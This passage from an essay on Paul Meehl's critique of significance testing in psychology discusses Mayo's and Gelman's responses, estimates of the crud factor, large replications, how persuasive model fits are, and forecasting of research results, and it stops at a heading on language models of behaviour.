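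This is an adequate defence of the test, but Meehl mainly objected to the inference drawn from it, and psychologists still need to know how to test their theories. Mayo's answer is to start with narrow claims. *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* holds that researchers can severely test broad theories only after they have learned enough from testing narrow ones. In psychology, she would begin with the measures and manipulations. For instance, some researchers had people unscramble words related to soap to see whether feeling clean made them judge immoral acts less harshly. Mayo would first check whether unscrambling the words makes people feel clean.

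### Gelman's continual revision

In his January 2026 blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .*, Gelman says he had read Meehl's 1967 paper several times before he noticed its central point, the contrast between physics and psychology. Physicists learn when more data eventually break their models. Copernicus's circular orbits gave way to Kepler's ellipses, and small departures from the ellipses later helped make the case for general relativity. When psychologists reject a null hypothesis that they never believed, Gelman says, they learn only that they now have enough data to estimate a bigger model.

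He wants researchers to build the best model they can, use it, look for where it fails and replace it when they can do better. He compares a model to a car, which its owner repairs until replacing it is less trouble. He does not conclude that psychologists should look for laws like those of physics. In his view, even well-known theories such as prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options, are gross oversimplifications that help people think but will never fit reality.

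Suppose the girls and boys in the example came from 20 schools, with five girls and five boys from each. In a simple model, girls are 5 points ahead at every school and all other variation is chance. The researcher uses the model to simulate many sets of scores and compares them with the real ones. In the simulations, the girls' lead varies from school to school with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. If the real figure is 14, and only about 1 simulation in 500 produces one that high, the model has failed in a way that suggests how to revise it. The researcher would then let the true lead differ between schools, and might add facts about the schools that could explain the differences.

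Gelman's approach has much in common with Mayo's. In the 2019 collection he called severe testing "a crucial part of statistics", though not the whole of it, and said that researchers rely on models largely because they keep testing them. But he disliked her emphasis on p-values and Type I errors.

A researcher who continually revises a model can explain away any failure by adding another term. Meehl, following Lakatos, required each change to yield new predictions that succeed. Gelman also wants researchers to judge their methods by how well they predict new data, but in his post he gives no rule for distinguishing a real improvement to a model from an excuse for its failure. He thinks Meehl took a good first step by identifying the problem, but "without offering much of a solution". That criticism is true of Meehl's 1967 paper, but his later work on consistency tests and amending theories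 went further.

### Learning from strong models that fail

A commenter, Zach, asked Gelman why psychologists should not test strong models. He wrote that no field expects its models to fit reality perfectly, and that psychologists might gain by proposing a model of how their data arise, seeing where it fails and trying again. Gelman replied that there are "too many things going on in a person's head" for physics-like models to work. He recommended the models used in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and in his own textbooks.

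The reply does not fully answer Zach, because Gelman's own method works only if a model is specific enough to fail, as the simple model of the 20 schools was. Their disagreement is partly about the word "strong", since a model can make precise predictions about one experiment without being proposed as a universal law.

Another commenter, gec, pointed out that researchers in some areas of psychology, including perception, memory and rapid decisions, already test and revise mathematical models. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published memory experiments in which he was the only participant. He memorised nonsense syllables, which had few associations to complicate the results, and later researchers have repeatedly confirmed the shape of his forgetting curve. Mathematical models of this kind do not extend easily to everyday life. gec said they can predict fairly well whether someone will recognise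 a patch of colour from earlier in an experiment, but not whether a face on the bus will remind that person of a childhood holiday. So Zach's advice suits narrow, well-controlled questions better than the broad ones that mostly concerned Meehl.

### Men's self-esteem and their partners' success

Mayo discusses a directional finding on which Meehl's, Gelman's and her own standards lead to different verdicts. In 2013 the psychologists Ratliff and Oishi studied whether men feel threatened when their female partners do well. They randomly assigned participants to write about a typical day or about a time their partner had succeeded, failed, succeeded where the participant had failed, or failed where the participant had succeeded. They measured participants' self-esteem explicitly, by asking them, and implicitly, through the positive words they associated with themselves.

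Men who wrote about a partner's success had significantly lower implicit self-esteem than those who wrote about a partner's failure, but neither group differed significantly from men who wrote about a typical day. Self-esteem was not significantly lower when the partner had succeeded where the man had failed, and the explicit measure showed no differences.

By Meehl's standard, the one successful prediction gives the theory little support. The researchers predicted only a direction, and thinking about a partner's failure could have produced the difference by making men feel better. If the study had enough statistical power, the failed predictions would count against the theory more than the success counts for it. Predicting the order of all five conditions would be riskier, because a random guess would have only a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

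Mayo accepts the finding as a statistical claim about the participants, if it passes a check for selective reporting. The check is needed because four independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one significant result about 19% of the time even if there were no real differences. She does not consider the study a severe test of the theory. Unlike Meehl, she would suspect the experiment before the theory. Men who resent a partner's pay rise might not mind remembering that she once cooked a good meal, so the writing exercise could have no effect even if the theory were true. She suggests measuring the same men's implicit self-esteem again later. Unchanged scores would give some reason to doubt that the measure had registered any effect of the writing.

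On Gelman's approach, a researcher would model all five conditions and both measures together, estimating the size of each difference and letting it vary from man to man, rather than sort the comparisons into successes and failures. If the model implied the largest drop when a partner succeeded where the man had failed, and the data showed no such drop, the researcher would revise that part of the model, perhaps by accounting for what each man wrote about. Mayo notes that the published study did not report this.

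Her check on the measure should probably come first. If the word associations do not reflect self-esteem, neither a riskier prediction nor a better model of the scores will show whether men feel threatened.

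## Are null hypotheses always false, and by how much?

Meehl's criticism of directional tests depends on both logic and facts about psychological data. He had good evidence that relationships in surveys are rarely zero, but much weaker evidence about their size.

### The Minnesota school leavers

In 1966 a testing programme at the University of Minnesota gave 57,000 pupils in their last year of high school a questionnaire about their families, plans, leisure activities and opinion of school. Meehl and Lykken analysed the answers but never published the study, which Meehl summarised in 1990. They began with 15 variables, including father's occupation, number of siblings and religion, and cross-tabulated every pair. All 105 tables showed a statistically significant relationship.

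They then treated each leisure activity and type of school club as a separate yes-or-no variable, which gave them 45 variables and 990 pairs. Of these pairs, 92% were significantly related, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. The median variable was significantly related to 41 of the other 44.

Meehl had already reported in his 1967 paper that 91% of pairs of variables were significantly related in data on over 55,000 pupils. Most of the exceptions involved a few variables that were unreliable or that grouped the pupils arbitrarily, so better measurement might have raised the percentage.

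Meehl's other large example was the MMPI, the personality questionnaire he and Golden had used to try out their consistency tests. Its developers had hoped that about 60 of its 550 items would distinguish men from women. When researchers published the answers of roughly 25,000 patients of each sex at the Mayo Clinic, 507 did. Men and women differed significantly on whether they liked poetry, whether their hands and feet were usually warm enough, and whether they thought Lincoln was greater than Washington. Meehl found some of these differences easy to explain and others baffling.

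Statisticians had made the general point long before. The online anthology *Everything Is Correlated* includes a 1938 article in which Joseph Berkson argued that no real measurements follow a normal curve exactly, so a test on about 200,000 observations would always reject the curve. He saw little use in running the test on a smaller sample if everyone knew what the result from a huge one would be.

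These data are strong evidence that the point null is nearly always false when researchers compare people as they find them. They are much weaker evidence about how far the truth is from the null, because even tiny effects are significant in samples this large. In a sample of 57,000, a correlation of about .008 is significant at the 5% level, and one of about .02 has a p-value below one in a million. With 25,000 men and 25,000 women, a difference of one percentage point in how many agree with an item is significant at the 5% level.

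Some of the Minnesota differences were much larger than that. Among Baptist pupils, 83% said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. If the two groups were equally large, this would be a correlation of about .17. Even among Lutherans, 67% of one branch of the church played an instrument or sang, compared with 58% of another, which on the same assumption would be a correlation of about .09. But Meehl and Lykken presumably chose these examples because they were striking, and Meehl did not report the average size of the relationships.

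### One in three or one in twelve

When Meehl estimated that a worthless theory has about a 1 in 3 chance of passing, he assumed a background correlation of .30, which gave an expected difference of 0.48 standard deviations between the two groups. He also assumed 37 people per group, the median he found when he leafed through several journals. In a study of that size, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.24 standard deviations, so the expected difference is about twice its standard error. A directional test at the 5% level requires a ratio of only about 1.65, so its power is about .64.

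If the researcher chose the direction at random, half of these significant results would be in the predicted direction, so the chance of success would be about 32% instead of 5%. A researcher whose common sense always picked the right direction would succeed 64% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the background correlation of .30. If it were .10, the groups would differ by only 0.16 standard deviations, power would fall to about .17, and a worthless theory would pass about 1 time in 12. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations and for larger studies.

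| Background correlation | 37 people per group | 500 per group | 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| .03 | .05 | .10 | .39 |
| .10 | .09 | .41 | .50 |
| .20 | .19 | .50 | .50 |
| .30 | .32 | .50 | .50 |
| .40 | .43 | .50 | .50 |

As the 1967 argument implies, the chance is close to one half in very large studies unless the background correlation is tiny. In the small studies Meehl was describing, it could be anywhere from just above the nominal 5% to over 40%.

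Meehl defended .30 with two examples. The clinical scales of the MMPI typically correlated .35 to .40 with one another, and the scales of a well-known vocational interest questionnaire averaged close to .40. But in both examples, the correlated scores came from the same person's answers to a single questionnaire. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks, which raises the correlations among its scales, as do the items that some MMPI scales share. These effects would not raise correlations in the same way when a theory relates a questionnaire to a school record or a laboratory task.

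### Later measurements

Much better data are now available. In *Recalibrating expectations about effect size*, Owens, Potter and colleagues (2021) calculated every correlation among 161 variables from a study of 11,875 American children aged 9 and 10. The variables covered mental health, personality, thinking skills, family life and much else. The researchers left out scales that shared items. The 12,880 correlations among such a mixed set of variables come close to Meehl's imaginary pot, although the researchers did not set out to measure the crud factor.

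| Pairs of variables | Median correlation, ignoring sign | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | .03 | .14 |
| From the same questionnaire or task | .04 | .38 |
| From different ones | .03 | .13 |
| On the same broad subject | .06 | .30 |
| On different subjects | .03 | .11 |
| Same person reporting both | .04 | .21 |
| Different people reporting | .03 | .11 |

The typical correlation was thus a tenth of the one Meehl assumed. A quarter of the correlations were .01 or smaller, too small to be significant even in a sample of 10,000. Adjusting for age, sex, race, family circumstances and research site reduced the median only slightly, to .02. Poor measurement does not explain the low figure either. Average reliability was .72 across the 53 scales for which Owens and colleagues could calculate it, and correcting a correlation of .03 for that level of reliability raises it only to about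 .04.

Some correlations in this dataset are much larger than the average, which affects how often a worthless theory would pass. If researchers drew pairs of variables at random and guessed the direction of each correlation, most of their successes would come from the minority of strongly related pairs, so I would not estimate their success rate from the median alone.

 

The success rate, roughly calculated from the published percentiles, is about 8% with 37 people per group, 19% with 500 and 32% with 5,000. Meehl's figure of 1 in 3 would then be about right for a study with 10,000 participants but too high for one with 74.

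But researchers do not choose variables at random. Someone with a theory about anxiety and impulsiveness will probably measure both with questionnaires, and often ask the same person to complete them. Large correlations are more common among pairs like these. One in ten pairs on the same broad subject had a correlation of at least .30, so Meehl's figure is realistic for some of the pairs that psychologists study, but far too high as an average.

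Correlations in journals are larger. In *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, Weinerová, Szűcs and Ioannidis (2022) collected 12,412 of them by hand from 243 studies and found a median of .17. A computer search of articles' text, excluding tables, found a median of .31, probably because authors write about their larger correlations. Neither figure measures the crud factor, because published correlations include ones that researchers had good reason to expect, and chance inflates those that reach significance in small samples. About 70% of the hand-collected studies made a directional prediction, so Meehl's argument still applies to much of this research.

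A more direct method is to correlate variables that should be unrelated. Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'*, did this for aggression, using two large surveys to correlate measures of delinquency and conduct problems with variables that had little theoretical connection to them. Many of the correlations were significant, and some approached or exceeded .10. Ferguson and Heene advised researchers not to count any correlation below .10 as support for a hypothesis. That rule would remove most background correlations, but in the data on American children, between a tenth and a quarter of all pairs exceeded .10.

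Mathematics also limits how strong background correlations can be. *The piranha problem* (2021) proves that many variables cannot all correlate substantially with one outcome unless they also correlate highly with each other. If the variables are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the outcome cannot add up to more than 1. For example, at most 11 such variables could each correlate .30 with children's exam results, and at most 100 could each correlate .10.

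This does not rule out Meehl's .30, because his variables were supposed to be related. Every pair of variables in a large collection could correlate at .30 if a single influence, such as social class, correlated at about .55 with each of them. Some sets of ability tests have a common factor this strong, but the data on American children suggest that a broad mixture of psychological measures does not.

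### Whether the idea is too vague

The psychologists Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens think researchers have used the idea of a crud factor carelessly. *Travel Grant Report by Amy Orben* describes how she read roughly 200 works that mentioned the crud factor and found it used and defined in many different ways. *Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) questions whether anyone could prove that the crud factor exists or estimate its size. It also calls the crud factor a "convenient tool" for dismissing unwanted results, although its existence ought to be a serious problem for psychologists.

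*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a 2020 analysis of research on violent video games, cites the crud factor when discussing why correlations of about .10 or less may mean little. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* (2025) uses Meehl's work to explain why some specialists in psychological measurement regard correlations of .10 to .30 as inconsequential. A correlation of .30 would be among the largest tenth in the data on American children, so it is hard to dismiss as typical background without evidence from the field in question. Researchers should be as willing to dismiss small correlations that support their theory as those that contradict it.

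Orben and Lakens defined the crud factor as the idea that, in correlational research, "all variables are connected through causal structures", which produce real correlations. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, quotes this definition and repeats Meehl's warning that the crud factor is not a Type I or Type II error. A stricter significance level therefore does not remove it. Careless answers and a tendency to agree with every question are a different problem, since they can create correlations between measures even when the traits themselves are unrelated. Meehl mentioned these effects in the same discussion, which made the two problems easier to confuse.

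A harder problem is that whether a correlation is uninformative depends on the theory being tested. The link between family income and vocabulary is background to someone testing a theory about birth order, but it is the main evidence for someone studying how poverty affects language. Researchers therefore have to estimate the crud factor for a particular theory and set of measures. This is an objection to using a single figure for all of psychology, such as Meehl's .30, but not to making separate estimates for each field.

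The neuroscientist Konrad Kording proposes a way to use such estimates on his web page *The Crud Factor*. Instead of asking whether a correlation differs from zero, a researcher asks whether it is unusually large compared with other correlations in the field. The test divides the observed correlation *r*, after a standard transformation, by a combination of the background spread σ and the sampling error in a study of *n* people:

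z = |atanh(r)| / √(σ² + 1/(n − 3))

Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of .15 among 1,000 people in a field where σ is .10. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 2 in a million. Kording's test gives about .15, because correlations of this size are common in the field. A million participants would lower that only to about .13. More data reduce the sampling error but not the background spread, σ, which here is the larger source of uncertainty once the sample exceeds about 100.

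The simplest version of the test assumes that background correlations follow a normal curve, but those in the data on American children do not. A normal curve would need a σ of about .04 to match their median and about .09 to match their 90th percentile. Researchers with enough data would do better to compare a correlation directly with the observed background correlations, though they would still have to decide which ones to include.

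Kording also shows that any such test has limited accuracy. If a direct causal link typically produces a correlation no larger than σ, and direct links are as common as background ones, a rule based on the correlation alone will misclassify at least 31% of cases. He argues that a better research design, such as random assignment, can overcome this limit because it changes the question.

### Random assignment

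Random assignment removes the main source of the crud factor, but Meehl thought in 1967 that almost any treatment would still have some effect. He cited findings that people remember nonsense syllables better when they smell the same peppermint as when they learned them, solve problems slightly less well in a messy room, and think better while squeezing a grip-measuring device. He gave no sizes for these effects, and he expected departures from zero to be considerably smaller in experiments than in surveys. In 1990 he confined his thesis mainly to correlational research. Lykken and others thought this was too cautious, but Meehl found their case strong rather than persuasive.

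In practice, as with Oakes's objection, the size of such effects matters more than whether they are exactly zero. The best evidence comes from large replications in which researchers register their methods and analyses in advance and publish the result whatever it is.

Three of these tested well-known findings from social psychology. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues examined *ego depletion*, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. Some participants first followed a complicated rule for responding to words on a screen, while others followed an easy one. In the same year Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people rated cartoons while holding a pen either between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. In 2018 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues tested whether people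 do better in a general-knowledge quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans.

| Finding | Participants | Earlier estimate | Replication estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion (standard deviations) | 2,141 | 0.62 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| Pen and cartoons (points on a 10-point scale) | 1,894 | 0.82 | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.16 |
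| Professors and hooligans (percentage points) | 4,493 | 13 | 0.14 | −0.71 to 1.00 |

The earlier estimate for ego depletion is an average from a 2010 review, and the other two come from the original experiments. All three replications rule out effects anywhere near as large. None shows that the effect is exactly zero, because no study of finite size could show that.

The intervals also don't fully rule out Meehl's argument. If the true effect of the ego-depletion task were 0.15 standard deviations, at the top of the interval, a theory that guessed its direction would pass about 10% of the time with 50 people per group, but 38% with 500. A second large project on ego depletion, published by Kathleen Vohs and colleagues in 2021, shows how small a change can make a result significant. Among 3,531 participants, the estimate was 0.06 and not significant. When the researchers included people whom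 their registered plan had excluded, the estimate rose to 0.08 and became significant.

Researchers often choose findings for replication because they doubt them, so these three may not be typical. *Many Labs 2*, a project led by Richard Klein and published in 2018, repeated a wider range of 28 studies, most of them experiments, with about 7,000 participants in each. Fifteen of the replications produced a significant effect in the original direction.

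That success rate of 54% is close to the one half that Meehl derived from his urns, but for different reasons. In the urn model, a prediction fails in a study this large because the real difference is in the opposite direction. Most of the 13 failures in *Many Labs 2* were instead effects close to zero. With several thousand participants per group, the studies could have detected an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, so many of the treatments apparently did very little in either direction. A worthless theory about treatments like these would usually fail a directional test, even in a large study.

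## What a good fit to data is worth

Background correlations do little to help a theory that predicts an exact value or the shape of a curve. Some behavioural theories consist of equations that seem to make such predictions, and their supporters cite how closely the equations match people's data. But most of these equations contain *free parameters*, numbers that the theory doesn't specify and that researchers adjust to get the closest match. A curve with five free parameters can often pass exactly through five data points, whatever they are.

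### Roberts and Pashler's argument

The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that a close fit to data is not enough to support a theory. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any other result was likely.

Suppose a theory of memory fits an experiment in which people recalled 62% of a list of words after a day. If the theory could have fit anything from 5% to 95% with different parameter values, the match is almost no evidence for it. If the theory allows only 60% to 65%, but the experiment was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 84%, the data don't rule out the values that the theory excludes. And if people nearly always recall 60% to 65% of such lists, the prediction carried little risk, even if both it and the data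 were precise, because nobody expected a result outside that range.

Roberts and Pashler also said they could find no theory that had won support mainly through good fits and then led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied with six proposed examples, three from psychology and three from other sciences, including Johannes Kepler's account of the planets' orbits. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler called the psychological examples flawed and said the others were cases of good practice, because it was easy to see that the data might have contradicted the theory.

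One of Kepler's earlier models of Mars's orbit missed some of Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's width. Kepler gave the model up because he knew Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that, but he might have kept it if the data had been cruder.

But this reply makes the historical claim hard to refute. A theory that lasts has presumably ruled out some outcomes, so Roberts and Pashler could count almost any successful example as good practice. Their logical argument is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the history.

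A different defence comes from research that applies the mathematics of quantum theory to human decisions. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* accepts that free parameters are suspicious in a model designed for one particular situation, but not in a general theory whose rules for building models are fixed in advance. Fixed rules do prevent researchers from inventing a new excuse for each experiment, but a good fit is still unpersuasive if the theory could have fitted every plausible result.

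Roberts later wrote on the website Science 2.0 that psychologists were still treating good fits as evidence without asking what other data the theory could fit (*Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*).

### One learning rate, three results

Even a model with only one parameter can fit both a result and its opposite. In *Beyond Goodness Of Fit*, Wills and Dome give an example from research on learning.

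Suppose a patient gets a rash whenever she eats apples. Later she gets a rash after eating apples with bananas, and another after eating carrots with dates. People who learn this tend to suspect bananas less than dates, because apples already explained the rash. Psychologists call this *blocking*.

A simple equation, the *delta rule*, can produce it. Each food has a strength, which starts at zero and represents how far the learner expects it to cause a rash. After every meal, the strength of each food in the meal changes by:

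change in strength = G × (1 − total strength of the foods in the meal)

The 1 stands for the rash, so the bracket measures how unexpected the rash was. *G* is the learning rate, a free parameter. The table shows the strengths after two meals of apples, two of apples with bananas, and two of carrots with dates.

| Learning rate, G | Bananas | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No difference |
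| 0.3 | .21 | .42 | Bananas weaker (blocking) |
| 1.2 | −.02 | −.48 | Bananas stronger |

With a rate of 0.3, apples have a strength of 0.51 by the time bananas appear, so the rash is less surprising and the learner learns less about bananas. With a rate of 1.2, the learner overcorrects. The first meal of carrots and dates raises each food to 1.2, and their total of 2.4 is far more than the single rash requires, so the second meal lowers each food to −0.48.

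Experiments of this kind typically find blocking, and a researcher could choose a rate that matches it closely, but could have matched either of the other results just as easily. If the theory rules out overcorrection by learners, however, the rate must lie between 0 and 1, and every positive rate below 1 makes bananas weaker than dates. Blocking is then a real prediction, and the opposite result would count against the theory. The delta rule's flexibility therefore depends on which rates its supporters allow, and they need to specify those rates before they see the data.

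### Listing what a model can do

In 2006, Mark Pitt and colleagues introduced a general way to do this, called *parameter space partitioning*. Researchers first define the patterns that an experiment could produce, such as "bananas weaker than dates". A computer program then runs the model with one set of parameter values, records the pattern and tries nearby values. Whenever it finds a new pattern, it starts another search from there. Without any data from participants, researchers get a list of the patterns the model can produce and the share of parameter settings that leads to each.

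Researchers can then compare the patterns a model can produce with what people do. Wills and Dome score a model on the share of observed patterns it can produce and the share of unobserved patterns it can produce, so an ideal model scores 1 and 0. They applied this to models of the inverse base-rate effect, the finding that people given conflicting symptoms often diagnose the rarer disease. The 2007 version of one model, the DGCM, scored .38 and .92, meaning it could produce under half of the observed patterns but nearly all of the unobserved ones. A model already known to be weak scored .01 and 0, which shows that ruling out many patterns is no merit if the model also rules out the ones that occur.

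Researchers disagree about how much flexibility is desirable. In the Iowa gambling task, people draw 100 cards from four decks. Two "bad" decks pay $100 a card but lose $250 overall for every ten cards. Two "good" decks pay only $50 a card but gain $250 overall for every ten. Each pair has one deck with frequent losses and one with rare, larger losses. Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*, ran two learning models, ORL and VSE, each with nearly 778 million combinations of parameter values. The table gives the share of combinations that produced each kind of marked preference.

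| Simulated preference | ORL | VSE |
|---|---|---|
| Good decks over bad | 87% | 31% |
| Bad decks over good | 5% | 22% |
| Rare losses over frequent ones | 8% | 47% |

Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues counted VSE's more even spread as an advantage. They also found that VSE fitted best across 1,428 records of the task, 40 of them simulated, and suggested that the search for a suitable model might be over. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* sets a stricter standard, under which a model is too flexible if it also produces patterns that never occur in experiments.

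The two views are compatible up to a point, because all three preferences occur. Healthy people often favour the good decks, for example, while some people with addictions favour the bad ones. A model that covers everyone has to allow for both, but it then gains little support from matching any one person's preference. A riskier test would be to estimate each person's parameters from the first 50 cards and predict their choices on the other 50, or to state beforehand which parameter differs in people with addictions.

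The usual corrections for flexibility don't settle this comparison. AIC and BIC, the two main measures Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues used to rank the models, reward a close fit and penalise each free parameter. Both models have five parameters, so they get the same penalty even though they spread their predictions very differently.

A single percentage cannot show how persuasive a fit is either. In 2015 Vladislav Veksler and colleagues proposed measuring a model's flexibility by the proportion of all possible data patterns it can predict. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, rejected the measure as unreliable. It gives absurd patterns the same weight as likely ones, so a model can seem restrictive by ruling out results that nobody expected. The share of parameter settings that produce a result has a similar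 weakness, because it depends on the range of settings considered. If learning rates between 0 and 2 are weighted equally in the rash example, half of them produce blocking, but if the range stops at 1, practically all of them do.

The list of patterns is still useful for checking whether a prediction depends on a lucky choice of parameter values. *Simulating object recognition with the Standard Operating Procedures (SOP) model*, published in 2026, varied four parameters of a learning theory over a thousandfold range to see where its predictions held or failed.

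### Theories that predict quantities and curves

Behavioural theories can make precise predictions even if, as Gelman suspects, psychologists never find universal laws. One of the oldest examples comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can detect between two weights is roughly a constant fraction of the weight. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 102, Weber's law implies that the same person will need a difference of about 4 grams at 200 and 10 grams at 500. The fraction is a free parameter, but one measurement fixes it. Every later measurement can then prove the law wrong, and those with very faint stimuli do.

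The delta rule also makes a prediction that few people would have guessed. Suppose a learner is certain that apples give a patient a rash and equally certain that bananas do, so each food has a strength of 1. The patient then eats both together and gets the usual rash. The rule predicts that both strengths will fall, for any learning rate between 0 and 1, because the learner expected 2 and got 1. Common sense suggests that the rash should confirm both beliefs. Experiments with rats in the 1970s found the predicted drop.

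Wilson and Collins (2019) recommend running a model on a computer before collecting data, to get predictions of this kind. Working through the equation can reveal consequences that its inventors didn't build in.

In Saul Sternberg's 1966 memory experiment, eight people memorised one to six digits, then saw a single digit and indicated as fast as they could whether it was on the list. Sternberg supposed that they compared this digit with the remembered ones one at a time. If each comparison takes equally long, response times should rise in a straight line as the list grows. They did, from roughly 435 milliseconds for one digit to 625 for six, or about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit.

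The experiment also tested whether people stop searching when they find a match. If they do, they will search about half the list on average when the digit is on it, and all of it when the digit is not. The line for "yes" answers should then be half as steep as the line for "no" answers, rising by about 19 milliseconds per digit if the "no" line rises by 38. Sternberg found nearly equal slopes and concluded, surprisingly, that people search the whole list even after finding the digit.

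The result was strong evidence against a search that stops at a match. It was weaker evidence for Sternberg's alternative, since James Townsend and others later showed that models in which people compare all the digits at once can produce the same straight lines. Structural equation models, which describe relationships among many variables, have the same problem. *How plausible is my model?* (2026) gives an example in which the usual measures of fit were satisfactory. A researcher would still have had to start by giving the model a probability of .43 to end up with .80, and .43 is well above an equal share among the similar models considered.

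Later models of response times make more detailed predictions. In Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person gives the corresponding answer. The model has to match the proportion of correct answers, as well as the average and spread of response times for both correct answers and errors. Its simplest version, with no bias towards either answer, predicts that errors take as long as correct responses. They often don't. *Fast and slow errors* presents a statistical tool for identifying such patterns, which researchers use to judge theories of how people decide. Modellers accommodated these differences in timing by letting the starting point and the quality of the evidence vary from trial to trial, which made the model more flexible.

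In 2002 Ratcliff responded to the charge that the model could now fit anything. He fitted it to an experiment in which people judged whether patches were bright or dark, then made up several plausible sets of results and showed that it could not fit them. This is the kind of evidence Roberts and Pashler had asked for, although Ratcliff, who invented the model, chose the made-up results himself.

A good fit is harder to interpret when the model is very large. Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan (2023) argue in *Statistical prediction alone cannot identify good models of behavior* that accurate prediction and scientific explanation inevitably diverge when researchers fit noisy behavioural data with neural networks that make few theoretical commitments.

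### How rarely theories predict a size

Precise predictions are very rare in the fields Meehl criticised and their neighbours. Edwards and Berry (2010), in *The Presence of Something or the Absence of Nothing*, examined the 20 most cited theory articles published over 25 years in a leading management journal. The articles contained 183 propositions, of which 164 gave the direction of a relationship and 19 stated that a relationship existed without giving its direction. None predicted a value or a range of values. Six described the form of the relationship, and three of those mentioned a specific feature such as a peak.

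Weinerová and colleagues examined 243 studies in social and developmental psychology, and none specified the expected size of a correlation. For *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, Böschen (2023) used software to search 57,909 articles and found one-sided tests in only about 4%. Many researchers predict a direction but use a two-sided test out of habit, so that figure doesn't show that directional predictions are rare.

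Many papers don't claim to test a theory. McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues (2021), in *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)*, found that 1,605 of the journal's 2,225 articles used the word "theory" or "theories". Only 15% of those, or about 11% of all the articles, explicitly claimed to test a theory's prediction. The coders often disagreed at first about which articles did so, so the figure is approximate. The two most-mentioned theories were both mathematical: signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, and prospect theory. Neither appeared in more than 27 articles.

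A theory stated only in words can be as flexible as any equation. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives the example of the hypothesis that stress impairs memory. The researcher can explain worse memory by saying that stress overloaded people's minds, and better memory by saying that it helped them concentrate. Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2015), in *Theory evaluation*, compare such theories to a forecast that tomorrow will be either rainy or sunny. An equation at least makes its free parameters visible, so other researchers can vary them and see what happens.

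Edwards and Berry suggest ways to get numerical predictions from theories that have no equations. Suppose that, according to a theory, a manager's support improves employees' performance only by raising their confidence. If support correlates .50 with confidence, and confidence correlates .40 with performance, the correlation between support and performance should be .50 × .40, or .20. A clear departure from .20 would count against the theory even if the correlation was positive and highly significant. The calculation assumes that the relationships are linear and that nothing else links the three variables, so the prediction could also fail because either assumption is wrong.

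### Forecasts before a study

Even a precise prediction is not very risky if everyone expects the result. After a study, people easily convince themselves that they knew the answer all along, so some researchers ask experts, laypeople or, more recently, language models to forecast the results beforehand.

Forecasts can supply the overall probability that a prediction succeeds, which Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a theory has a probability of .10 and its prediction is certain to succeed if the theory is true. If well-informed forecasters give the predicted result an 80% chance, a success raises the theory's probability only to .10/.80, or about .13. If they give it a 20% chance, a success raises the probability to .50.

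This works only if the forecasts are reasonably accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects predictions about research. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, although expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, so researchers would do better to average many forecasts than to rely on a few confident experts.

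*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists' predictions were no better than those of simple rules, and often worse. The scientists overestimated how well interventions would work and how many published findings would replicate.

This optimism can make an ordinary result look surprising. Suppose treatments usually have half the effect that forecasters expect. If forecasters predict an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations and the study finds 0.2, the result is typical, and a theory that predicted 0.2 deserves little extra credit. Researchers can correct for this bias if they know how far off earlier forecasts were.

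Forecasts may also make it easier to publish studies that find no effect. In a talk, *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt said forecasts could reduce bias in decisions about which studies to publish. An editor who sees that most forecasters expected a large effect has a reason to value a precise study that found almost none.

Forecasters may expect a result because they already believe the theory, which makes the theory's prediction look less risky than it was. Researchers could address this by also asking them what result they would expect if the theory were false.

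## Does a model that predicts people resemble the mind?

Researchers now train language models to predict what people will do in psychological experiments. Accurate predictions can tempt researchers to conclude that the model works as people do, for example by storing, weighing and forgetting information in similar ways. They can also tempt researchers to conclude that the model's behaviour supports a theory of why people act as they do. The second conclusion often depends on the first, because a model that reaches human answers in a different way may not show why people give them.

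The claim that a model works the way people do is a substantive theory, and accurate predictions are the evidence for it. Meehl would have asked whether those predictions were likely to fail if the claim were false.

### Centaur

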